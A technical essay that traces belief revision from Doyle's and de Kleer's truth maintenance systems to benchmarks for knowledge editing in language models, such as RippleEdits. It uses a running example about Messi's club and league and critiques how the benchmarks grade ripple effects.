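A program that works out Messi's league from his club can store the reason along with the conclusion. If the club changes, the program can look up which conclusions depended on it. Jon Doyle built a system on this principle in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system. It keeps track of which beliefs currently have support but cannot check whether they are true.

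The truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, a separate program that contains the knowledge about football and draws the inferences. The problem solver sends every inference to the truth maintenance system, which stores it and works out what to believe given everything stored so far. The truth maintenance system treats each statement as a symbol with no internal structure (de Kleer, 1986, *An Assumption-based TMS*), so it would work the same way if "Messi plays for Inter Miami" were replaced with "p17".

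### IN and OUT

Doyle's system has a node for each statement, labeled IN if the program currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not. OUT does not mean false. "Messi lives in France" and "Messi does not live in France" are separate nodes, and both are OUT if the program has no reason to believe either.

A justification records the beliefs on which another belief rests. In its simplest form, it has an in-list and an out-list of nodes, and it is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. A node is IN when it has at least one valid justification. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid.

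The out-list makes defaults possible. Somebody who plays for Inter Miami normally lives in the United States, but he could commute from abroad:

- in-list: plays for Inter Miami
- out-list: commutes from abroad
- conclusion: lives in the United States

The program assumes that Messi does not commute unless it has a reason to believe that he does. A similar justification lets it infer that he lives in France if he plays for Paris Saint-Germain. The justifications for his league have empty out-lists, because a player competes in his club's league wherever he lives.

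The edit (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami) then consists of withdrawing one premise and adding another. The table shows the labels after each step, followed by two further changes:

| Step | Paris club | Miami club | Commutes | Lives in France | Lives in US | Ligue 1 | Major League Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | IN | OUT | OUT | IN | OUT | IN | OUT |
| Withdraw the Paris club | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT |
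| Add the Miami club | OUT | IN | OUT | OUT | IN | OUT | IN |
| Add "commutes from abroad" | OUT | IN | IN | OUT | OUT | OUT | IN |
| Withdraw "commutes from abroad" | OUT | IN | OUT | OUT | IN | OUT | IN |

The league and the country both change without being mentioned in the edit. In the fourth row, a new belief removes an old one, which classical logic does not allow. In the last row, "lives in the United States" comes back without a new inference because the system had kept its justification. Messi's birthplace is a separate premise that none of these changes affects, so it persists without a frame axiom.

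After each change, the system relabels the nodes roughly as follows:

1. Start from the node that changed, and collect every node whose label might depend on it through a chain of justifications.
2. Set the labels of all these nodes aside.
3. Mark a node IN once it has a valid justification whose nodes all have settled labels. Mark it OUT once none of its justifications can still become valid.
4. Repeat step 3 until it settles no more labels. Any nodes left over depend on each other in a circle. If they could only support one another, mark them OUT.

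Step 4 enforces Doyle's ban on circular support. Suppose the program has inferred that Messi pays tax as a US resident from the belief that he lives in the US, and has also stored the reverse inference. If he leaves Inter Miami, the two beliefs could keep each other IN indefinitely with no other support. Doyle therefore requires every chain of support to end outside the circle.

Some sets of justifications have no acceptable labelling. Suppose a node's only justification requires that node to be OUT. Marking the node OUT makes the justification valid, so the node should be IN, but marking it IN makes the justification invalid, so the node should be OUT. De Kleer notes that loops with an odd number of these OUT conditions can keep the algorithm running forever, and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

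A belief can also have several justifications. Suppose an official register lists Messi as a Florida resident, and the program stores this as a second justification for "lives in the United States". If he then leaves Inter Miami, "plays in Major League Soccer" goes OUT, but "lives in the United States" stays IN because the register still supports it. A program that deleted everything it had inferred from the club would lose this belief too, despite the register entry.

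### Contradictions

Suppose instead that there is no register, and the program learns that Messi spends every night in the Bahamas. To report that this contradicts his living in the United States, the problem solver adds a justification for a special contradiction node, which should never be IN.

The system follows the justifications back from the contradiction to a belief it accepted by default, "lives in the United States", which depends on "commutes from abroad" being OUT. It then adds a justification for "commutes from abroad", based on his playing for Inter Miami and spending his nights in the Bahamas. That node goes IN, so "lives in the United States" and the contradiction go OUT. If the report about the Bahamas later turns out to be wrong, withdrawing it reverses these changes.

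This procedure is called dependency-directed backtracking. An ordinary search program that reaches a dead end undoes its most recent choice, whether or not that choice contributed to the dead end. De Kleer illustrates the waste with a puzzle about three unknowns, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Each value requires a lot of computation, and the result for y must differ from the results for x and z.

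Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 slow calculations. Undoing only the latest choice each time takes 14, of which eight are unnecessary. For example, the program finds that y = 0 and z = 0 conflict when x is 0, then tries the same pair again when x is 1. A program that stores the reason for the conflict can determine that x was irrelevant. Storing intermediate results as well leaves only six calculations, one for each value of each unknown.

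### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Doyle's system works with only one set of beliefs at a time. To compare what follows if Messi stays in Paris with what follows if he moves, it has to switch between the two assumptions and relabel the nodes each time. De Kleer wanted to find faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to consider many incompatible possibilities together. His version stores each node with the sets of assumptions it follows from.

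He calls such a set an environment, and a node's collection of environments its label, which replaces IN and OUT. Take three assumptions: (a) Messi plays for Inter Miami, (b) he does not commute from abroad, and (c) the Florida register is correct. "Plays in Major League Soccer" has the label {a}. "Lives in the United States" has two environments, {a, b} and {c}. If the program gives up a, it keeps all the labels and only checks whether the remaining assumptions, b and c, contain a complete environment for each node. They contain {c}, so "Lives in the United States" is still supported, but "Plays in Major League Soccer" is not.

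An environment that leads to a contradiction is a nogood. Any set that contains a nogood is also contradictory, so the system stores only nogoods that contain no other nogood. Similarly, it leaves {b, c} out of a label that includes {c}, because a statement that follows from {c} also follows from {b, c}.

In an example of de Kleer's, the program infers y = 0 from x + y = 1 and x = 1. The equation x + y = 1 holds in {A, B} and in {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds in {A, C} and in {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood. To find the label of y = 0, the program combines every environment of one premise with every environment of the other:

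| For x + y = 1 | For x = 1 | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | keep |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | drop, because it contains the nogood |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | drop, because {A, B, C} is enough |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | keep |

Here the system needs no separate check to rule out circular support. If the only reason for p is q and the only reason for q is p, both have empty labels, because neither follows from any assumption.

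The system can require a lot of computation, because n assumptions form 2^n possible sets. De Kleer nevertheless considers it practical with a thousand assumptions, because it records only the smallest environments and because contradictions usually appear in small sets, which rules out most of the larger ones. He argues that it is hard to construct a problem that makes the system examine all 2^n sets, unless the problem takes about that much work to set up or has about that many solutions.

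But problems with many solutions can be easy to write down. Suppose a conclusion needs ten conditions, and each condition follows from either of two assumptions. Twenty-one justifications describe the problem, yet the conclusion's label has 2^10 = 1,024 environments.

Withdrawing an inference is harder than giving up an assumption. If Inter Miami left Major League Soccer, the program would have to remove the link between club and league and then recompute every label that depended on it. If a nogood also depended on the link, the program might have to revise every label. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any inference that may later prove wrong, so that the program can reject the assumption instead. This works if the designer knows in advance which rules might change.

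He also remarks that working out which earlier conclusions still hold when the assumptions change is another instance of the frame problem. His labels solve it for conclusions whose derivations the program has stored. Almeida and Casals report that most of these early systems ran only on toy examples. The exceptions they name are DART, an expert system with an architecture like Doyle's, and GDE, a program for diagnosing faults that used de Kleer's version.

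### What the stored reasons leave out

Both versions propagate changes only through justifications that the problem solver has supplied. If somebody enters "Messi plays in Ligue 1" as a premise, changing his club leaves it IN. A rule that contradicts the premise would reveal the conflict, but the program would still need a way to resolve it.

Backtracking can revise a default, but it has no basis for choosing between premises. Suppose "plays for Paris Saint-Germain" and "plays for Inter Miami" are both premises, and a rule allows a player only one club. The justifications favour neither. A person knows that the edit should win because it is newer, but that is a fact about the edit, not about the reasons for either belief. When several defaults contribute to a contradiction, Doyle's system has to pick one to revise, and the justifications alone do not determine which. AGM theory, the dominant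 formal account of rational belief change, requires an order of preference among beliefs, but Almeida and Casals note that it offers little guidance on where to get one.

The direction of an inference can also differ from the direction of causation. In the lamp circuit, a truth maintenance system would store "switch 1 is closed" and "the lamp is off" as its reasons for believing that switch 2 is open. If somebody opens switch 1, the system loses one of its reasons and marks "switch 2 is open" as OUT, although nobody has touched switch 2. Dropping the belief would be right only if the first report about switch 1 had been mistaken. To avoid this error, the program would have to attach a time to each fact or use causal laws.

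### Keeping reasons or keeping only consistency

Doyle's system implements what philosophers call the foundations view, that a person should give up a belief when the reasons for it are gone. On the rival coherence view, a person may keep a belief even after forgetting the reasons for it, as long as it fits with their other beliefs. When beliefs stop fitting together, the person should change no more than is needed to restore the fit.

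Messi's country of residence is a good argument for recording the reasons for beliefs. Suppose a program believes that he lives in France only because he plays in Paris. When he joins Inter Miami, "lives in France" does not contradict anything, since a player can live in one country and play in another. A program that merely restores consistency with the smallest possible change will therefore keep the belief, even though its only reason is gone. The league is easier to update because a rule makes the old league incompatible with the new club.

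The argument for coherence is that people mostly do not remember their reasons and could not store them all. Few people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could say where they learned it. If losing the reason meant losing the belief, the rest would have to stop believing it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued along these lines in the 1980s. A defender of foundations can reply that such a belief has become a premise, but then the person will keep it even if the book they learned it from turns out to be full of errors, which is what storing reasons was supposed to prevent.

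Formal theories of belief change face the same choice. AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set that contains all its logical consequences. Suppose an agent believes that Messi plays for Paris (p) and that if he plays for Paris, he plays in Ligue 1 (p → q). The set then also contains q, that he plays in Ligue 1. If the agent gives up p, the remaining beliefs p → q and q do not imply p, so the smallest change keeps q even though it was derived from p. A more elaborate preference about which beliefs to keep could remove q, but nothing in the set marks q as derived. Almeida and Casals list this among the standard criticisms of the theory.

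One remedy is a belief base, a finite set of explicitly held beliefs from which the program recomputes everything else. If the base contains only p and p → q, removing p also removes q. This matches the result under the foundations view without storing any justifications, provided whoever builds the base includes only the basic facts.

Revising beliefs by their recorded reasons seems the better standard for edits wherever the dependencies are known, because consistency alone can't identify facts that an edit has left unsupported. The argument from memory is a good defence of people who keep beliefs after forgetting the reasons for them, but it does not show that those beliefs are correct.

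### Supports in a knowledge graph

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (July 2026) contains a theorem that makes the standard precise for knowledge graphs, which store facts in a form much like the triplets used in knowledge edits. The paper separates stated facts from derived ones.

A set of stated facts is a support for φ if, together with the constraints, it entails φ, and removing any member would break the inference. The theorem covers any action that removes some stated facts, possibly adds others, and leads to a consistent state. If the old state entailed φ and the new state does not, then every support for φ has lost at least one member, because a support that had lost none would still entail φ.

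The paper also gives a stronger version, in which an entailed fact disappears exactly when every one of its supports loses a member. This version is correct when nothing that the action adds supports the fact, but an action can create a new support. If Messi had moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Marseille, "plays in Ligue 1" would have lost its old support but gained another from his new club.

The result matches the Florida register example, where "lives in the United States" survived because it had lost only one of its two supports. But the knowledge graph has no equivalent of an out-list. If an action only adds facts and the new state is consistent, the new state entails everything the old one did. Adding the fact that Messi commutes could not remove a conclusion about where he lives, so this kind of graph cannot express the default.

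Removing a derived fact also requires a choice, because it means breaking every support for that fact, and a support with three members can be broken by removing any one of them. The constraints don't determine which one to remove. The paper leaves that choice to whoever writes the rules or uses the reasoner. Doyle's system similarly cannot choose between premises.

Removing facts correctly is difficult in practice too. The paper's method gave identical results with five existing reasoners, but in tests of modes that update earlier results instead of starting again, some answers were wrong after facts had been removed. De Kleer had similarly complained in 1986 that few of the systems that allowed direct withdrawal did it correctly.

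### Facts that a language model learned directly

The classical systems can drop the old league because they recorded the reason for believing it. A language model may have no record that Messi's league follows from his club. Sports reports usually just mention that he scored in Ligue 1, without deriving the league from the club, and a model can learn the league from many such sentences in the same way as it learned the club.

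In the theorem's terms, the old league would be a stated fact. A stated fact is its own one-member support, so removing the club does not affect it. In a knowledge graph, the new club would also entail Major League Soccer, and a constraint that allows only one league would make the reasoner report a contradiction. A language model does not run this check before it answers, which may be one reason some old facts survive a weight edit. However, a model could also work out the league from the club when asked, and its answer alone does not show whether it did this or recalled a stored league.

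One response is to keep the beliefs and the links between them outside the model. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) does this for a question-answering model called Macaw, leaving its parameters unchanged. The system stores each of Macaw's yes-or-no answers as a sentence with a truth value and a weight reflecting the model's confidence. It also has a list of weighted constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail".

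A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for the assignment of truth values with the lowest total penalty. Changing one of the model's answers adds that answer's weight to the penalty, and breaking a constraint adds the constraint's weight. For example, the model answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Marking "plant" false would have broken further constraints, including those linked to its being a tree, so the solver marked "vertebrate" false.

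The system can also add the model's earlier answers to the prompt. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 constraints. The scores after all the questions were:

| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
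|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Consistency is the percentage of constraints that the system's answers satisfied, counting only constraints whose condition the system accepted. F1 combines the share of true statements that the system accepted with the share of accepted statements that were true. Macaw accepted about 98 per cent of the true statements, but only about 54 per cent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. Using the solver and the reminders together raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6.

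Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the test was made. People labelled some of the statements by hand, and Kassner and colleagues derived the other labels using the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforces. A system that follows these constraints will therefore tend to match the labels. Macaw is also an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how much a current one would gain.

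In the test closest to an edit, a small trial, a person corrected the wrong beliefs in the store, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The system then continued with the solver. Accuracy and consistency both ended up two percentage points higher, beyond the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves, so the corrections spread modestly to other beliefs.

The solver can also spread mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the system's beliefs also included that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints linked such features to being a cat. Together they outweighed both Macaw's answer and a strong constraint against a rat being a cat, so the solver wrongly marked "a rat is a cat" as true. Reminders have a similar weakness. After wrongly answering early on that a poodle is not a mammal, the model also answered that a poodle is not a dog.

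Although BeliefBank stores links between beliefs, it works more like the coherence view than like Doyle's system. It does not record why it accepted a belief, and it gives up a belief only when keeping it carries a larger penalty than the alternatives. This could go wrong with Messi's league. Suppose "plays for Inter Miami" has a weight of 1.0, "plays in Ligue 1" has 0.9, and the constraint that makes them incompatible has 0.8. The solver would break the constraint and keep both beliefs, because that carries the smallest penalty. If the constraint's weight were 1.0, the solver would reject Ligue 1 instead, so the result depends on weights that somebody has to set.

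REFLEX, from *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), comes closer to storing reasons. It builds a graph of statements relevant to a question and the inferences that, according to the model, connect them to the possible answers. A MaxSAT solver then changes truth values to minimize inconsistency. REFLEX discards every inference that still conflicts with the resulting beliefs, leaving a smaller, consistent graph that supports the chosen answer.

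This is useful for explaining an answer, since the remaining rules are consistent with it, but it would be risky after an edit. If the model were confident enough in the old league, Ligue 1, the solver could keep it, and REFLEX would then discard the rule connecting the league to the club. The graph would be consistent only because REFLEX had removed the reason for changing the league.

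## RippleEdits: testing which facts change and which stay

Anyone testing an edited language model has no stored justifications to consult, so they have to decide beforehand which facts should change and which should stay. Cohen and colleagues did this for several thousand edits in RippleEdits, the set of test questions they published with their definition of a ripple effect.

The definition treats a model's knowledge as a set K of triplets. An edit δ replaces one triplet (e, r, o) with (e, r, o′). Its ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triplets the model must then add, change or delete for K to match the world after the edit. The edit's severity is the number of triplets in R(δ). Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, since the Colosseum would also be in France and Romans would presumably speak French. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would affect far fewer facts.

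R(δ) contains only facts that should change. Later papers often also use "ripple effect" for accidental damage to other facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* calls the wanted changes positive ripple effects and the damage negative ripple effects.

### Six tests

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their tests with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe, who has no real connection to Prince, one of his siblings.

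| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
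| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | the same woman as before |

Both composition tests use two-step questions. Composition I questions are about the new object in the edited fact, as in "Which league does Messi's team play in?" Composition II questions identify the edited subject through another person or thing, as in the question about Antonela Roccuzzo's husband. Logical generalization questions require a fact that follows by a rule, such as "Which league does Messi play in?", without spelling out the steps to it. Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects, like siblings or awards.

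### From Wikidata to test questions

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triplets. There are three groups of edits:

- 2,000 recent edits are real facts that somebody added or changed in Wikidata during 250 days after July 2022, so the models had probably not seen them in training.
- 1,000 random edits are false facts about subjects ranging from obscure to well known.
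- 1,000 popular edits are false facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

These add up to 4,000, although Cohen and colleagues give 5,000 in their abstract. To make a false fact, they took a true one and replaced its object with one from another triplet with the same relation. For instance, London might replace Paris as the capital of France. In one of their examples, Bill Gates is married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

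Most of the manual work on RippleEdits went into the dependencies between relations. Each of its 54 relations, r, has a handwritten list, D_r, of the relations that depend on it. The list for "mother" includes sibling, brother, sister, aunt and uncle. Each relation on a list also has a handwritten rule that gives the new answer after an edit. This is close to Thielscher's list of which facts can influence which others, but RippleEdits uses it to grade answers, not to carry out the edit.

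RippleEdits uses the relations on the list to test logical generalization and other relations to test relation specificity, where the old answer counts as correct. If a relation is left off the list by mistake, the outdated answer is therefore marked right and the updated one wrong. For example, if somebody had forgotten that a footballer's country of residence depends on his team, a model that sensibly updated Messi's residence to the United States would lose a point for specificity.

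Cohen and colleagues checked 200 random questions by hand and found that all of them made sense and 98.5 per cent were grammatical. A question made sense if its types matched, which rules out sentences like "The sibling of LeBron James is Los Angeles". A question could therefore pass even if the rule had produced the wrong answer.

An edit counts towards the score only if the model gives the new object when asked for it, and a question counts only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. Facts missing from the original model therefore cannot explain a low score. The drawback is that each model and method is tested on a different set of questions. On average, 29 per cent of the questions about recent edits remained for GPT-2, and 94 per cent of those about popular edits remained for GPT-3.

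*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that write by filling in blanks rather than from left to right. Of 100 popular edits, between 18 and 99 passed the first check, depending on the model and the editing condition, and the paper warns against comparing scores from subsets that differ this much. When it compared only the edits that worked in both conditions, logical generalization was the same, but only eight or nine edits were left.

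### Results for GPT-2 to GPT-3

Cohen and colleagues tested models that are now old, from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, through GPT-J, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They tried three methods of editing weights. ROME and MEMIT change selected layers directly, while MEND trains a second network to work out the change. They compared these with a simple in-context edit, which precedes the question with a sentence beginning "Imagine that", such as "Imagine that London would have been the capital of France".

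The RippleEdits paper summarises the average accuracy of the weight edits as 38 to 66 per cent, but its tables include one higher average, 71.4 per cent for ROME on GPT-NeoX with recent facts. This is also the only case where ROME beat the in-context edit. The in-context averages ran from 69.9 to 90.3 per cent.

An average over all six tests hides most of what happened. These are the scores for LLaMA, in its version with 7 billion parameters, on the popular edits:

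| Test | ROME | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Composition I | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Composition II | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Average | 49.4% | 81.3% |

Subject aliasing was easy for every method. Preservation was easy here too, partly because a model could pass by naming any one of the old objects. Without these two tests, ROME averages 24 per cent and the in-context edit averages 72 per cent.

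For GPT-2, Cohen and colleagues also averaged the scores over the three groups of edits:

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Relation specificity | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Composition I | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Composition II | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

The relation specificity results are perhaps the most surprising. The model had answered each of these questions correctly before the edit, and the correct answer had not changed, yet after the edit it failed more than 60 per cent of the time. So the same edits changed too few of the dependent facts and also damaged facts about the same subject that did not depend on them. In classical AI terms, they failed at both the ramification problem and the frame problem.

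The in-context edit cannot erase anything the model has stored about Prince, but it can still interfere with the model's answers. LLaMA got about a fifth of the specificity questions on popular edits wrong.

### What the models answered instead

The robot that lost track of the spoon did so by leaving an old record in place. If edited language models failed in the same way, their wrong answers would mostly be the old ones. Cohen and colleagues checked this by sorting 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method:

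| Model and method | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Some other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every row, at least 68 per cent of the failures were something other than the old answer. Inertia alone does not describe them.

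The percentages probably understate inertia, though. When a question tests relation specificity, the old answer is correct, so it can't appear among the failures. Such questions make up about a fifth of those on recent and random edits and about 30 per cent of those on popular ones, and models often got them wrong after weight edits. If, for example, they accounted for 40 per cent of ROME's failures on GPT-2, the old answer would make up 45 per cent of the remaining failures, compared with 27 per cent of all failures, but still not a majority.

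Answering "unknown" is also a different failure from naming the wrong person. In Doyle's terms, the old belief has gone OUT and no new one has come IN. This can be sensible when the edit is false. A model told to imagine that Bill Gates is married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina may well not answer a question about her relatives. GPT-3 declined to answer 49 of 100 logical generalization questions, against 28 for the much smaller LLaMA, which may be why GPT-3 scored lower on that test.

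### Siblings and mothers

To write an answer key, Cohen and colleagues had to solve a small ramification problem for every relation on their lists. One of their own examples suggests how slippery this is. They give a rule for edits to siblings:

(e, sibling, e′) and (e′, mother, z′) ⇒ (e, mother, z′)

A person's mother is also the mother of that person's sibling, so if Carminowe becomes Prince's sibling, Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's mother. But in the paper's example of relation specificity, this edit leaves Prince's mother unchanged. If "mother" is on the list for "sibling", the procedure the paper describes could not have produced this example, because specificity questions only use relations that are not on the list.

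The paper's text does not establish whether RippleEdits marks correct answers as wrong. The marking depends on the rules in the released code, which could follow either the paper's rule or its example. The rule and the example can also be read as agreeing about Prince. Being a sibling is symmetric, so the rule can be applied with Carminowe in the place of e. Carminowe then gets Prince's mother, while Prince keeps the mother he had. Applying the rule to both men at once, using the facts from before the edit, fails because they would swap mothers and still not share one.

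Siblings have the same mother, but like the constraint on the two switches, this does not determine which fact should change. One way to choose is to make the fewest changes. Tyka Nelson has to remain Prince's sister, so if he gets a new mother, she needs the same one, which makes two changes. Giving Carminowe a new mother takes only one. But if Carminowe has three sisters, they need the new mother too, which makes four changes, so changing the Nelsons' mother now takes fewer. It seems absurd that who Prince's mother is should depend on how many sisters Carminowe has.

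Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, discuss the same ambiguity for fathers. If A and B become siblings, B's father may have adopted A, or A's father may have adopted B. Either adoption would make the edit true, but they cannot both have happened. Citing earlier work on editing by events, they say that the choice cannot be resolved when an edit is written in the usual form. Their rules list both outcomes and let a user or another program choose.

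The edit does not include a description of what happened. If a genealogist has discovered that Prince's mother had another son, the record of Carminowe's mother should change and that of Prince's should not. If Carminowe's mother has adopted Prince, Prince's record should change instead, and it is unclear whether Tyka Nelson is still his sister in the relevant sense. The two may also be half-siblings who share only a father, in which case neither mother changes and the constraint that siblings share a mother is false. The triplet (Prince, sibling, Nicholas Carminowe) is compatible with all of these cases. An editing method marked wrong on the mothers would not have failed, because the request did not contain enough information for a right answer.

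The rules are more ambiguous for some relations than for others. A player's league follows from his club, so if an edit gives him a club in a different league, his league should change too. Nobody would move the new club into his old league instead. Ambiguous rules are therefore probably not the only reason for the low scores on logical generalization, but a perfect score may still not be a sensible target.

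### Missing facts or missing rules

Dong and colleagues ran the popular edits on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, both released in 2024, using four methods that change parameters. Without the added rules they study, logical generalization was between 16.5 and 23.7 per cent. The larger model was hardly better than the smaller one. Both are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

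They also had an objection to the benchmark. To work out where a graduate of some university lives or studied, a question may rely on Wikidata's record of the city where the university is. If the model believes that the university is in another city, it can reason perfectly from the edit and still get a wrong mark. Cohen and colleagues had tried to prevent this, for example by checking that a model could name the new mother's children before asking it about the new siblings. Dong and colleagues went further and made new versions of the questions. One version kept only questions whose connecting facts the model could supply itself, and another put those facts into the prompt. For Llama-3-8B with MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, the scores were:

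| Version of the questions | Logical generalization | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 33.2% |
| Only connecting facts that the model knows | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| Connecting facts stated in the prompt | 33.1% | 68.4% |

Removing the questions where the model lacked the connecting facts made almost no difference (middle row), so missing facts do not explain the failures. The model had both the new fact and the connecting fact but did not combine them.

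Stating the connecting fact in the prompt doubled the score for composition. This is limited evidence that the model combined the facts, because the connecting fact often contains the answer. If the prompt mentions that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, a model asked for the league of Messi's team can copy the name. The score for logical generalization stayed at about a third even with the connecting fact in the prompt, which suggests that the model did not apply the rule connecting the facts.

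### Rules mined from a database

A benchmark built on hand-written rules covers only the relations that someone had time to write rules for. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the rule-writing. They took questions from two existing sets, MLaKE and MQuAKE, and looked up the people and things mentioned in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They then used a program called AMIE3 to find patterns among the resulting facts, and a language model wrote new questions from those patterns.

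They report a gap of up to 24 percentage points between edited facts and the facts that should follow from them. The scores below are for MLaKE and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method and model | Edited facts | Facts that should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
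| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

The 24 points come from the first row, which shows an almost total failure on the entailed facts. But the edits themselves had mostly failed too, and Cohen and colleagues would have excluded most of them before testing any other facts. The last row shows the opposite result on the entailed facts for Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes the individual units associated with a fact. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalizes well. But an edit that did not work is unlikely to have changed the model's answers about other facts. GPT-2 was more likely giving answers it had learned before the edit.

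Their sample questions support this suspicion. One, derived from a question about where the astronomer Carl Sagan worked, asks for his occupation. The listed answer is "author", which does not depend on his employer. Another question lists Cornell University as the college where he studied, but Sagan taught at Cornell and earned his degrees at the University of Chicago.

A deeper problem with the rules is that AMIE3 finds regularities, which need not be consequences of anything. Under one mined rule, a page is another page's main topic if the two have the same thumbnail picture. The paper's leading example uses the pattern that spouses usually have the same citizenship: if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, her husband John Profumo, Britain's Secretary of State for War, should become Australian as well. Learning that a woman is Australian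 is some evidence about her husband's nationality, but changing her citizenship does not change his. This is Thielscher's distinction between evidential and causal information, which a miner cannot draw if it only counts how often facts occur together.

The automatic method covers more relations than Cohen and colleagues' lists, but it leaves out the judgement that went into them. Testing it on stronger models would not fix this, because a model that correctly did not treat Profumo as Australian would get a lower score.

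### Facts further away

RippleEdits only tests facts within two steps of the edit. Cohen and colleagues point out that it doesn't check whether an edit to the capital of France leaves the population of Poland unchanged. They add that such a test would be hard to build because there are so many facts and no automatic way to tell which ones an edit should affect. Fodor described a similar difficulty in his discussion of the frame problem.

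Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the damage without deciding on every fact separately. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) did this for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of replacing it. They took 584 biology topics, collected Wikipedia topics at increasing distances in meaning, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B did the most damage near the target and less further away. Each method's damage varied with distance in nearly the same way on three other models, so the method seems to matter more than the model.

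A model's internal activity may be a better guide than distance in meaning to what an edit will disturb. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compare the activity that two facts produce in one layer of the model. The more this activity overlaps, the more likely an edit to one fact is to disturb the other. Over 11,427 facts, their measure's correlation with the actual disturbance was on average 62.2 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Someone planning an edit could use the measure to choose which facts to protect or test, including facts that no dependency list would connect.

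Results also depend on how popular the edited subject is. In RippleEdits, ROME on GPT-2 scored 53.6 per cent on logical generalization for random edits and only 5.7 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts, so their edits are more severe. They also conclude from the preservation test that old knowledge is easier to retain for popular subjects. But relation specificity scores were clearly lower for popular edits than for random ones in six of the seven combinations of model and weight-editing method, and the same in the seventh.

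Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied this on three Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemma 4 with 31 billion, all from 2026. They built a graph of 432,562 facts and called a fact popular if many other facts have the same object. They then taught a model a false fact, such as Lyon being the capital of France, by fine-tuning it on 150 questions about that fact and 500 other questions meant to keep its other knowledge stable. Afterwards they asked the model about facts up to five steps away in the graph. The flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

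Answers flipped at every distance from one to five steps from the edited fact. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. Editing popular facts also generally did more damage to other facts, though this pattern was clear only in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and noisy in the others. Similarity between names explained little of the flipping, because fewer than one pair in a hundred had nearly identical names. The flip rate for those pairs was about 63 per cent, against 35 per cent for pairs with very different names. Larger models were not more resistant, since errors spread least in the smallest one.

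RippleEdits was built to find a different failure. Zhang and colleagues count any change from the original answer as an error, so their flip rate does not measure whether the model made the changes the update required.

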